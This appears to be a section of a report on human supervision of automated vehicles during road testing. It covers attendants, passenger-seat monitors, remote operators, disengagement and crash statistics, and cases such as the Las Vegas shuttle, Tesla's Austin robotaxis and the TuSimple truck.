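| Shuttle attendant | Usually | A stop button, and a hand-held controller if it is within reach | Often, because shuttles are slow | No |
| Safety driver on a bus with a second crew member | Yes | Yes | Yes, if attentive | Yes, if passengers allow it |
| Monitor in the front passenger seat | Mostly | Can stop the car but hardly steer it | For some errors | Mostly |
| Remote operator driving the vehicle | Only through cameras | Yes, over a network | Only at very low speed | Yes, with one vehicle |
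| Remote assistant | Only after the vehicle asks for help | No | No | No |

### Shuttle attendants

On 8 November 2017, a small electric shuttle began carrying the public around a 0.6-mile loop in central Las Vegas, and a truck hit it at about midday the same day.

NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes a shuttle with no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. The French company Navya built it, and Keolis, a public transport operator, ran it at no more than 16 mph. The attendant, a former coach driver, could control it in two ways. Stop buttons on the wall turned off the motor and applied the brakes. A hand-held controller could also steer the shuttle and sound its horn, but Keolis kept the controller in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

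The truck was reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected it from 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres short, as Navya had programmed it. Just before it stopped, the attendant pressed a stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm, but the truck driver was watching a pedestrian on his other side. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

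The attendant had seen the truck and had eleven seconds, more than six times as long as the safety driver has in the van example. But the only control within his reach was a stop button, and the shuttle had already stopped. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. This was also Keolis's policy. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told the federal government that trained drivers would be able to take control if needed.

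The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who had assumed the shuttle would stop far enough away. It said a contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Keolis then told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

BSI's January 2020 definition would have covered this attendant, but the later wording would not, because he could not take over the driving from where he stood. The Las Vegas collision is a good argument for the later wording, although it is uncertain how much the controller would have helped. The horn would probably have alerted the truck driver. Reversing would have been harder, because the attendant would first have had to check for traffic behind.

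The attendant was watching the truck, so the collision is not evidence that serving passengers distracts attendants. But he had plenty of other work. According to Navya's training booklet, attendants received passengers, looked after their security, and reported errors to a control centre. They also requested stops and operated the doors. Over the following year, the shuttle carried 32,827 people in 1,515 hours, or about one new passenger every three minutes.

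An attendant's best protection is that a shuttle drives slowly and brakes gently. A shuttle that slows from 16 mph to a stop over 27 metres, roughly as this one was programmed to do, brakes at about 0.9 m/s². If standing passengers limit emergency braking to 4 m/s², then by the formula used for the delivery van, the attendant has about three seconds to notice that the shuttle has not begun to slow. That is enough time to finish a sentence and look up, but not to help someone with a pushchair. The attendant has much less time if a pedestrian steps out close to the shuttle.

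#### The Paralympic village

On 26 August 2021, Toyota's e-Palette, an automated electric bus, was travelling at low speed when it hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a junction in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. He had cuts and bruises and missed his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

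Toyota (2021) explained that the vehicle had detected a person in the junction while turning right and stopped. The operator on board judged that it was safe and started the vehicle moving again, then checked the junction and began to slow down manually. When the sensors detected an approaching pedestrian, the automatic brakes came on and the operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the vehicle hit Kitazono before it fully stopped.

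The day after the collision, Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, said the operator had been using a joystick and the vehicle was travelling at 1 or 2 km/h when it hit the athlete (BusinessLIVE's *Toyota ends use of self-driving car in Olympic Village* (2021)). At 2 km/h, a vehicle covers less than half a metre in the 0.83 seconds that Californian test drivers took to respond to an alert. Unless the e-Palette had been going much faster before it braked, Kitazono must have been very close when the operator and the sensors reacted.

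This operator had controls within reach and used them, but the mistake was the earlier decision to set off. The system had stopped correctly and was waiting for a person to confirm that the way was clear, and the operator's confirmation let the bus proceed. A company that gives an attendant this power needs to make sure the attendant has a better view of the junction than the sensors have. One person inside a bus may not have that view when people are crossing from several directions.

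Toyota blamed conditions at the junction as well as the operator. It found that the two guides there could not keep track of everyone and had no adequate way to coordinate with operators. When the service resumed on 31 August, operators controlled acceleration, braking and stopping manually. Toyota also added crew members and increased the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20. This is Toyota's account of its own vehicle, but the changes were expensive and embarrassing enough to suggest that the company took the problem seriously.

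### A bus with two crew members

A Scottish bus service did not make one person responsible for both the vehicle and the passengers. The CAVForth project ran five automated buses between Fife and the west of Edinburgh, across the Forth Road Bridge, from May 2023 until 14 February 2025, according to Stagecoach's page *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1*. The buses travelled at up to 50 mph, so a crew member selling a ticket when the system made an error would have had little chance of correcting it.

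Each CAVForth bus had a safety driver at the wheel and a "captain" who took tickets, helped people board and answered questions. ITPro's *Meet the CAVForth project* reports that both were professional bus drivers and swapped jobs to relieve the monotony. The safety driver rested their hands on the wheel and could return the bus to manual control by tapping the brake pedal. The bus automatically recorded the five seconds before and after each takeover, and drivers gave their feedback at the end of the shift, so neither crew member had to log events on the road.

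The system could manage about 90% of the route, so the safety driver also drove part of each trip by hand, such as the exit from the depot. This kept the driver's skills in use and gave the driver breaks from monitoring, which may be a reason not to automate the last tenth of a test route too soon.

The arrangement does well on all four questions, but it depends on passengers leaving the driver alone. ITPro's reporters urged the driver to take his hands off the wheel to make their video more interesting, and he eventually did, smiling for the cameras. Nothing went wrong, but a driver cannot feel the wheel begin to turn when his hands are off it. A screen, a sign or a captain willing to intervene would help. A company also needs to tell its drivers that they may refuse such requests, even from journalists invited by its publicity department.

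Highways News' *Public-use driverless bus service begins operation in Scotland* explains that the captain, the second crew member, supported research on how passengers accept automated buses and showed what a future service with a single captain might feel like. Safety was not the main reason for the role. One of the project's staff told Traffic Technology Today that the British code of practice separately required a safety driver.

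CAVForth therefore planned to reduce the crew to one in a different way from Uber, which kept the person in the driver's seat and gave them the co-driver's work. CAVForth intended to remove the safety driver once the bus no longer needed one, and keep the captain. A captain who is walking around the bus while it travels at 50 mph cannot intervene in its driving, and would not be expected to under this plan.

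The BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped* reports that the service ended because too few people used it and that the project cost an estimated £6.1 million. The trial shows that a company can separate the two jobs in daily service, but it didn't test whether separating them prevents collisions.

### Monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board (Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). TechSpot reported that the monitor normally sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene if the system failed. On some trips, the monitor sat behind the wheel.

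A monitor in the passenger seat can see the road ahead almost as well as a driver can, though the mirrors point towards the driver's seat. The monitor had a switch to stop the car but no pedals, and could reach the steering wheel only by leaning across. A monitor in that seat therefore does not meet SAE International's definition of an in-vehicle test driver.

If a van has stopped ahead, a stop switch may be nearly as good as a brake pedal. A thumb already on the switch might even be quicker than a foot, provided the switch makes the car brake hard. But a switch can't correct sudden wrong steering. In the earlier example, the car reaches the lane marking in 0.9 seconds, while stopping from 40 mph takes about 2.6 seconds even with hard braking. The monitor could slow the car but not keep it in its lane. The monitor also couldn't accelerate out of a junction, or drive off a level crossing after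 the car had stopped there.

There is a reasonable case for using a passenger-seat monitor as a stage between a safety driver and an empty car. A person who can only stop the car is less likely to mask the system's small errors by correcting them, so the company learns more about how the car copes. The monitor can also reassure passengers and call for help. The case is much stronger if tests with a safety driver who has full controls have already shown that steering errors are very rare, because the monitor cannot reach the steering wheel to correct them.

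#### From monitors to empty cars

Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla had begun offering rides without a monitor. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one such car operated at a time, in a small part of the service area. In July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026).

Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors by August. According to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), the evidence came from an independent website that tracks the cars, not from a Tesla announcement.

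Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, its main figures cover 3.1 million miles driven without a monitor in six cities in Texas and Florida between 22 January and 18 October, including about 2.1 million in Austin. The report leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still had to have a safety driver at the wheel.

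Some cars still carried monitors. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* cites a federal filing about a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seater, that drove into a water-filled pothole in August with a monitor on board. It adds that where Tesla lacks permits for driverless operation, it tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers. By late 2026, Tesla therefore ran empty cars in some places and cars with conventional safety drivers in others, and it used passenger-seat monitors much less.

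#### The crash record

Most of what outsiders know about these cars' crashes comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In June 2021, it ordered companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system had been in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. The original order covered any such crash that caused injury or property damage.

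Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by February 2026. Fortune (2026) calculated a crash rate from an estimated 800,000 miles and compared it with two figures for human drivers. TechSpot gives another estimate that accounts for crashes people never report to the police.

| | Average distance per crash |
|---|---|
| Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, nearly all with monitors | 57,000 miles |
| American drivers, all crashes, allowing for unreported ones | 200,000 miles |
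| American drivers, minor collisions, by Tesla's own figures | 229,000 miles |
| American drivers, crashes reported to the police | 500,000 miles |

Depending on the comparison, the robotaxis crashed about four to nine times as often as people do. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, but even the lowest rate in that range is well above one every 200,000. The figures also count different things, which is a bigger problem for the comparison than chance.

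In May 2026, Tesla released descriptions, previously withheld as confidential, of the 17 crashes it had reported up to March. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most were not the automated system's fault, but some were worrying. EVWire, which reproduced the descriptions, gives the average speed as 5.9 mph. In several cases, another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab hit a stationary Tesla.

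It would be wrong simply to remove those cases, because people also get hit while waiting at traffic lights, and the human figures include those crashes. But a company must report a scrape at walking pace, while two motorists would often drive away without reporting it. The robotaxis also drove on city streets, whereas the human averages include long motorway journeys, which have fewer crashes per mile. The mileage was also an estimate. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who warned that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

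The later figures are also hard to use. AutoGuide, in an article written with AI and then edited, counted 43 robotaxi reports in NHTSA's file by November, up from 22 in July, with a median speed of 1 mph. Dividing Tesla's 3.1 million miles by 43 would give a misleading number of miles per crash, because the reports include crashes with monitors on board but the mileage excludes those trips. Crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia, are in a separate file for driver assistance.

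At one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, an average American driver would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one, so Tesla's July figure was weak evidence. The October report is stronger evidence, though Tesla supplied both the counts and the estimates for human drivers. Tesla claimed that nobody had been injured in the 3.1 million miles, whereas human drivers would have had about nine crashes with injuries. It also reported no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, but the estimate for human drivers was only a little over half a collision, so they would probably have had none either.

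None of these figures measures how well the monitors did their job, because NHTSA's file does not include crashes that the monitors prevented. They presumably prevented some, as Electrek noted in March.

### Remote operators

A remote operator steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice while the system keeps driving. For instance, if a car stops at some cones, an assistant might confirm that it may pass them on the left, but the car would still brake by itself if a worker stepped out. At most robotaxi companies, remote staff advise the software and do not drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

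Tesla also lets remote staff drive. It told lawmakers that these staff may do so below 10 mph, so that it can move a car from an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it (TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026)). This is sensible, since a car stuck across a junction endangers others. But remote operators have crashed two of Tesla's cars, according to the crash descriptions it released in May.

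In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. That July, Electrek (2026) found a third such crash in the federal data, in Houston. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out how often remote driving ends in a crash.

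A monitor was sitting behind the wheel in both of the Austin crashes, according to TechCrunch. A car travelling at 8 mph can stop within about a metre once somebody brakes hard, so a monitor who was ready to intervene should have been able to prevent the first crash. However, the monitor had just handed the car to another person, and people naturally trust a colleague who has taken over. Even when both have working controls, each can leave the watching to the other. A company that uses remote driving during tests should tell the person in the car that the duty to intervene continues, whoever or whatever is driving.

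#### Delay and view

Video takes time to reach a remote operator, and the operator's commands take time to reach the vehicle. In 2017, Navya could technically have driven the Las Vegas shuttle from its control centre in Lyon, but the NTSB reports that the company never did because the network delay would have made this unsafe.

Suppose the two delays total a quarter of a second. At 40 mph, the car travels 4.5 metres in that time. In the van example, a remote operator has 1.45 seconds instead of 1.7, which is a tolerable loss. For the sudden steering error, the time falls from 0.6 seconds to 0.35, and hardly anybody could respond that fast. At 10 mph, the car travels only 1.1 metres during the delay, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit. A varying delay is harder to cope with than a constant one because the operator cannot learn to allow for it.

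These figures apply to an operator who is already watching. If the car has to call for help first, the operator must look at the right screen and work out what is happening. In the takeover experiments, even people sitting in the car took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a request.

A remote operator also has less information than a safety driver. A safety driver can feel that the car has not begun to slow, and can feel the steering wheel turn. A remote operator usually has only pictures of what the cameras cover. If the software uses the same cameras, low sun or dirt on a lens may hide a cyclist from both the software and the operator, so the operator is a less independent check than a person looking through the windscreen.

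A more basic limitation is that a remote assistant gets involved only when the car requests help. The assistant can therefore help with problems the system detects, but not with the undetected failures for which a test needs a safety driver.

#### One person, several vehicles

Remote staff save money mainly if each looks after several vehicles, but nobody can watch several roads continuously. A person who divides their attention equally among ten cars watches each one for six seconds per minute. The arrangement can work only if the vehicles drive safely without a watcher and wait for help when they need it.

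Even then, two vehicles may need help at once. If each of *n* vehicles needs help for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). When one vehicle needs help, the chance that at least one of the others also does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The table uses *p* = 1/30, from an assumed two minutes of help per vehicle per hour.

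| Vehicles per person | Share of time that two or more need help | Chance that another vehicle also needs help when one asks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | 4% | 26% |
| 20 | 14% | 47% |

More than a quarter of requests would compete with another one, even though a manager might find the 4% for ten vehicles acceptable. Waiting for help would be a nuisance if the car were in a parking bay, but dangerous if it were on a railway line.

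A company can reduce the problem greatly by letting its staff share the calls. With 100 vehicles and ten people, the ratio is the same, but more than ten vehicles need help at once less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation still assumes that vehicles get into difficulty independently. A power cut that switches off the traffic lights, or a software update with a new fault, could leave dozens of them needing help in the same minute. The company then needs far more people than its average workload requires, or vehicles that can safely wait a long time.

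### Vehicles that can stop by themselves

Companies that want to run vehicles without a constant watcher have a serious argument, because a Level 4 vehicle can by definition bring itself to a stable stop. Jim Fleming of Fusion Processing, which developed CAVForth's driving system, told ITPro that the bus "will behave safely in the event of a fault" even if the safety driver does nothing. The bus has two control systems that do the same work and a third that checks that they agree. If the vehicle can always stop safely, a delay in remote help hardly matters, and neither does a lapse of attention by somebody on board.

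The argument is stronger because people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. A company might prefer to spend money on a better emergency stop than on a person who will catch only some of the remaining errors. Doing without a person in charge on board also seems to work for some vehicles. Electrek reported in March 2026 that Waymo had more than 2,500 robotaxis operating this way, that they had driven over 127 million miles, and that, according to published research, their rate of crashes with injuries was 85% below that of human drivers.

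However, the argument depends on the vehicle recognising that it is in difficulty so that it can stop safely, and when a vehicle is still under test, the test is supposed to find out whether it can do this. Fleming's example was a stone knocking out a sensor, a failure that a system can detect. In Tempe, the sensors were working, but the software failed to predict that a woman would continue across the road. A third computer that compares two others can detect when one is broken, but not when both contain the same mistaken assumption, because their outputs will match.

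The vehicle must also stop somewhere safe. Nevada law defines a "minimal risk condition" as a reasonably safe state, which may include a complete stop. The Las Vegas shuttle stopped as intended but stayed in the path of a reversing truck for eleven seconds. A vehicle stopped in a live motorway lane would be in much greater danger.

Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's vehicles on the roads where they drive. Another company's prototype may also be labelled Level 4, but the label describes what the company intends the vehicle to do. Until the company has evidence that its own vehicle detects its errors and stops in suitable places, neither a remote assistant nor an attendant whose only control is a stop button can replace a person in the driver's seat.

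## Judging whether a safety driver makes testing safe

A trained person in the driver's seat, with full controls and no other duties, ought to make a test safer. To know whether they do, a company has to find out how often its drivers fail to correct a dangerous error and how often they cause a crash by intervening. Disengagement reports, the best-known public record of road testing, don't include either number.

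### What makes an intervention good

An intervention is good if it was needed, came in time and was the right action. In the van example, a driver who brakes hard 25 metres from the van meets all three conditions. A driver who brakes hard at 15 metres takes the right action too late. One who swerves into an occupied lane may act in time but takes the wrong action.

A takeover that seemed necessary to the driver may seem unnecessary afterwards, when an engineer finds that the car was about to brake. This will be true of most takeovers by a sensible driver. A company can use that finding to judge its software, but it should judge its drivers by what they could have known at the time.

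Missed interventions are the hardest to find. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction and the driver doesn't notice, there is no takeover and no crash, so the event appears in neither the intervention log nor the crash records. Even if the log contains hundreds of good interventions, reviewers can't tell from it how many the driver missed.

### Why a better system can be riskier to test

The safety of a test depends on the system and the driver together. Suppose a dangerous error is one that will end in a crash unless somebody intervenes. Then:

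crashes per mile = (dangerous errors per mile × share missed) + crashes per mile caused by interventions

The figures in this table are invented, and they leave out crashes caused by interventions.

| Dangerous errors | Share the driver misses | Crashes with the driver | Crashes without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 0.1% | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 2% | One per 50,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
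| One per 10,000 miles | 10% | One per 100,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | One per 2,000,000 miles | One per 1,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the system's errors become ten times rarer, but testing becomes twice as risky because the driver misses twenty times as large a share of them. The risk falls again only when errors are so rare that the driver's lapses hardly matter. The first three rows are also much worse than the average American driver's record of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. To match that record with a system that makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles, the driver could miss no more than 0.2% of the errors.

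Safety drivers probably miss a larger share of the vehicle's errors as those errors become rarer, because people check a reliable machine less. It is not known whether that share rises fast enough to cancel out the improvement in the vehicle. To find out, a company would have to measure the share missed at two stages of the same test programme, with similar errors and similar drivers.

To be 95% confident that drivers miss fewer than 2% of dangerous errors, a company needs to see them catch about 150 in a row. At one error per 1,000 miles, this takes 150,000 miles, or 100 working days for the ten-car fleet in the cost example. Showing that they miss fewer than 0.1% requires about 3,000 errors without a miss, which takes 20 times as long, and the engineers will have changed the software many times by then.

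A company can learn faster by also counting errors that happened to do no harm, such as running the red light at the empty junction. Engineers can search the car's recordings for moments when it broke a traffic rule or passed too close to somebody, then check whether the driver reacted. This is tedious, but these errors are much more common than crashes, and a driver who misses one might as easily have missed a worse one.

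### Koopman and Osyk's safety argument

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a company would have to show before claiming that human supervision makes its road tests safe. Philip Koopman is a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The argument has three parts:

- The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
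- The supervisor manages failures adequately once they occur.
- The system's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can effectively supervise.

Driver monitoring, breaks and limits on hours can provide evidence for the first part, and closed-course tests of drivers can provide it for the second. Most companies that call their safety drivers highly trained are referring to these two parts.

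The third part is about the car, and good drivers cannot make up for failing it. If a prototype sometimes steers suddenly out of its lane, the driver has about 0.6 seconds to start steering back, and even an alert professional will often be too late. The company then has to fix the fault on a closed course before testing on public roads.

Safety also depends on how often the system fails. If it fails every few seconds, the company should stop the test and go back to development. If it fails fairly often, the driver stays attentive, and the main dangers are that the driver responds badly or gets tired. Koopman and Osyk think the worst case, which they call the "valley of degraded supervision", is a system that fails too rarely to keep the driver engaged but too often to be safe without an attentive driver. If failures are rarer still, even a rather inattentive driver makes little difference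 to safety.

A company therefore has to revisit its argument as the software improves, and probably has to supervise its drivers more strictly in the middle of a test programme than at the start. Uber instead reduced supervision when it removed its co-drivers in 2017.

The curves that Koopman and Osyk draw to illustrate the valley are hypothetical, so a company can't use them to work out where the valley begins or how deep it is. But the argument is still useful because it implies that the company needs evidence of how its drivers perform with this particular car, which a training certificate can't provide.

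### Counting disengagements

For years, California published how many miles each company's cars drove per disengagement. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). These figures may not be a reliable way to rank companies, since some companies in the data had questioned its value.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on how readily drivers take over. In the earlier invented example, the driver who acted at the first suspicion took over 2,095 times, and the one who waited took over 280 times with the same software. By this measure, the second driver's company looks more than seven times better, although it had four times as many collisions.

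A company that wants a good disengagement figure, perhaps to impress investors, therefore has a reason to discourage takeovers. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made a related complaint in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019). He argued that the state should have measured the safety of testing rather than the quality of prototypes, and that it was pushing companies towards unsafe practices.

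Later reports had the same weakness. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed California's reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that drivers started an average of 86% of disengagements, some purely out of caution. The reason for each takeover matters too. *DRARL* (2025), which draws on road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, separates takeovers that reveal a fault in the car's driving decisions from those with another cause, such as an obstacle on the road.

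Researchers have also used disengagements mainly to study the system, and have paid less attention to how well the driver intervened. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) notes that earlier work often concentrates on how frequently disengagements happen, under which conditions, and which technical failures cause them.

California's DMV dropped disengagement reports in its 2026 rules because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies now report hard braking and system failures, in which the test driver took over because a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably.

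The new measure is better because it removes most of the penalty for caution, but it may leave out the errors for which a safety driver is most needed. In Tempe, no sensor had broken and the software ran as written, so if an attentive driver had braked for Elaine Herzberg, Uber could have argued that there was no malfunction to report. The company also decides which takeovers count, and the measure still omits cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't.

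### Replaying events in simulation

Developers replay takeovers in a simulator to find out which were needed, as Google did with its early ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest published account of the method. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

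Waymo's engineers took the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment of the takeover, simulated the same version of the software from that point, and checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap did not necessarily mean a collision, because the other person might have reacted. For example, the car might slow for a pedestrian, and the driver might see that the pedestrian isn't crossing and take over to keep up speed. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind passes through it because it follows its recorded movement, in which it never had to brake. In such cases, the engineers replaced the other vehicle's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.

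In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated car touched nothing. The cars had 20 actual contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle, and the simulations showed another 27 that the drivers had apparently prevented. Excluding one actual contact that happened with nobody at the wheel, the drivers apparently prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%.

The other 41% should not all be counted as failures by the safety drivers. At least 14 of the 20 actual contacts were other vehicles running into the back of Waymo's car, usually while it was stopped or slowing, and a safety driver can seldom do much about that. Nearly all of the 47 events involved a mistake or traffic violation by somebody else. The report is therefore good evidence that Waymo's drivers were still preventing collisions in 2019, but much weaker evidence about how many of the system's own errors they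 missed.

Replay also depends on assumptions about how other people would react. In one event, a vehicle came towards the car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the car stopped in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. For simplicity, the models also gave every person a single fixed response, although a real driver may be alert or looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some events that were harmless in simulation might have been collisions.

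A newer paper has the same difficulty. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that simulates what the car's software would have done after a takeover. In its example, a test car is turning left at a T-junction when the safety operator takes over and lets an oncoming vehicle pass at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the car goes first, brakes less and gets through, and the paper presents the takeover as inappropriate. But the car gets through only because the simulated oncoming driver slows down to yield. The operator could not know that the real driver would do so, and it was sensible not to test this on a public road.

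Nobody can check such a prediction directly, because real traffic produces only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead simulates both the original event and the alternative. The researchers run a scene once, rerun the identical scene with the car moving differently, and compare the second run with a model's prediction. This can expose a poor model. However, the other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the test doesn't cover how they would react to the change, which is the hardest part of replay to get right.

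Replay is still the best available way to tell a needed takeover from an unneeded one, particularly over the first second or two. It cannot find missed interventions, because each replay starts from a takeover.

### Monitoring records, staged faults and crash rates

Driver-monitoring records help to estimate how often a driver would miss a sudden error. If a driver spends 5% of the time on glances too long to allow a response, they will miss roughly 5% of sudden errors for that reason alone. The real share will be higher, because the camera doesn't detect daydreaming or excessive trust. In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a supervisor could have concluded from the recordings that she would miss about a third of sudden errors before one happened.

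Schwall and colleagues expected Waymo's trained drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do, because the company selected them carefully, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. This is plausible, but they based it on working conditions rather than a measurement, which would require a known number of errors.

Only staged faults on a closed course directly test whether a safety driver will intervene correctly. The company decides when the car will fail, so it can count the misses, time each response and see whether the driver chose the right action. However, drivers expect faults on a test track. A company could make the test more realistic by scheduling hours of ordinary work there and introducing a single fault late in the day, but making drivers wait 400 hours for each fault would be impractical. The results are therefore likely to overstate how well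 drivers will perform on the road. A driver who misses staged faults will probably do worse on the road, and a perfect score is only mildly reassuring.

Crash rates measure what the public cares about, and they reflect both the system and the driver. But a change in safety takes many miles to show up in them. With the invented figures above, a fleet would have about 10 crashes in a million miles at the first stage and 20 at the second, barely enough to tell the two stages apart. The ten-car fleet would need more than two and a half years of working days to drive each million miles. Even Waymo's 6.1 million miles revealed little about severe collisions, as Schwall and colleagues point out, although they were enough to detect fairly large differences in the rate of minor ones.

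A company therefore has to combine these measures. It can find a problem within days from monitoring records and within weeks from staged faults, but a crash rate mostly confirms what has already gone wrong.

### Interventions that do harm

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car on its left began to move into the same lane to get round a truck. According to Waymo's (2018) collision report to the state, the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved into that lane to pass. The test car's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, and the rider was injured.

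In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive, wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist but the system had been tracking both vehicles. In a simulation, the system slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) replied "Of course it would have" to the claim that the system would have avoided a collision.

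The scepticism is fair, since Waymo owned the software, ran the simulation and posted the result without the data behind it. The claim is still believable, because sensors that cover every direction are good at tracking a motorcycle behind the car, and slowing down from 21 mph is easy.

The driver acted quickly and had a good reason to take over, because a car was moving into the lane. The mistake was steering into another lane without knowing that it was empty. Braking might have created a risk from behind, but it would have kept the driver out of the motorcyclist's path. This is an argument for training drivers to take control and slow down first, and to swerve only if they already know what is beside them, but a poor argument for telling them to take over less.

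Waymo's report recorded the car as in "conventional mode" because the driver had taken over. A count of crashes while the system was driving would leave out this crash, and so miss the harm caused by interventions. The 30-second rule in the 2021 federal reporting order avoids this problem.

The risk of causing a crash by taking over doesn't justify a much higher threshold for doing so. In the example of the two drivers, caution is still better unless more than about one in 120 of the extra takeovers causes a collision. A company can check this by counting the crashes and near misses that follow takeovers.

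#### The TuSimple truck

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a driver and an engineer aboard swerved left at 65 mph on a highway, crossed another lane and scraped a concrete barrier. The crew had just switched the automated system back on after a disengagement. According to a Wall Street Journal article based on the company's internal report and reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the system had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that it should have erased.

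TuSimple blamed human error. In a statement quoted in The Drive's *TuSimple Self-Driving Trucks Are Ignoring Safety*, the company said the two operators had re-engaged the system without completing all the necessary steps. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that, by the company's account, the safety driver then took over the steering and prevented a worse crash, though the impact damaged a radar unit.

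Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disputed that human error fully explained the TuSimple crash. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), a post on Koopman's blog, suggested the company was using its crew as a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

The critics have the better argument, even if the crew skipped a step. People who restart a system many times a week will eventually skip one, and the designers could have made the software discard old commands or refuse to start. TuSimple later upgraded its system, and its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, called the cause a "correctable flaw" and accepted responsibility, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

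The takeover was the right action and did not cause this crash, though it came too late to avoid the barrier, as is likely with a sudden steering error at that speed. The danger came from handing control back to the system. A company that measures the harm done by interventions should therefore include the whole sequence, from the takeover until the system is driving normally again.

### Withdrawing the driver

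A developer eventually has to decide whether the system can drive without anyone ready to take over. A good crash record with a driver aboard is not enough, because it depends on both how often the system makes dangerous errors and how many of them the driver misses. Suppose the system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and an excellent driver misses 0.1% of them. The fleet crashes once in a million miles, which looks better than the average motorist, but without the driver it would crash once every 1,000 miles.

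Before removing the safety driver, the company needs to know how often the system would have crashed without one. It can estimate this by replaying every takeover to see whether the car would have crashed, then adding the crashes that happened despite the driver. It also has to replace whatever else the driver was doing, such as noticing that it had begun to rain or driving the awkward stretch out of the depot by hand.

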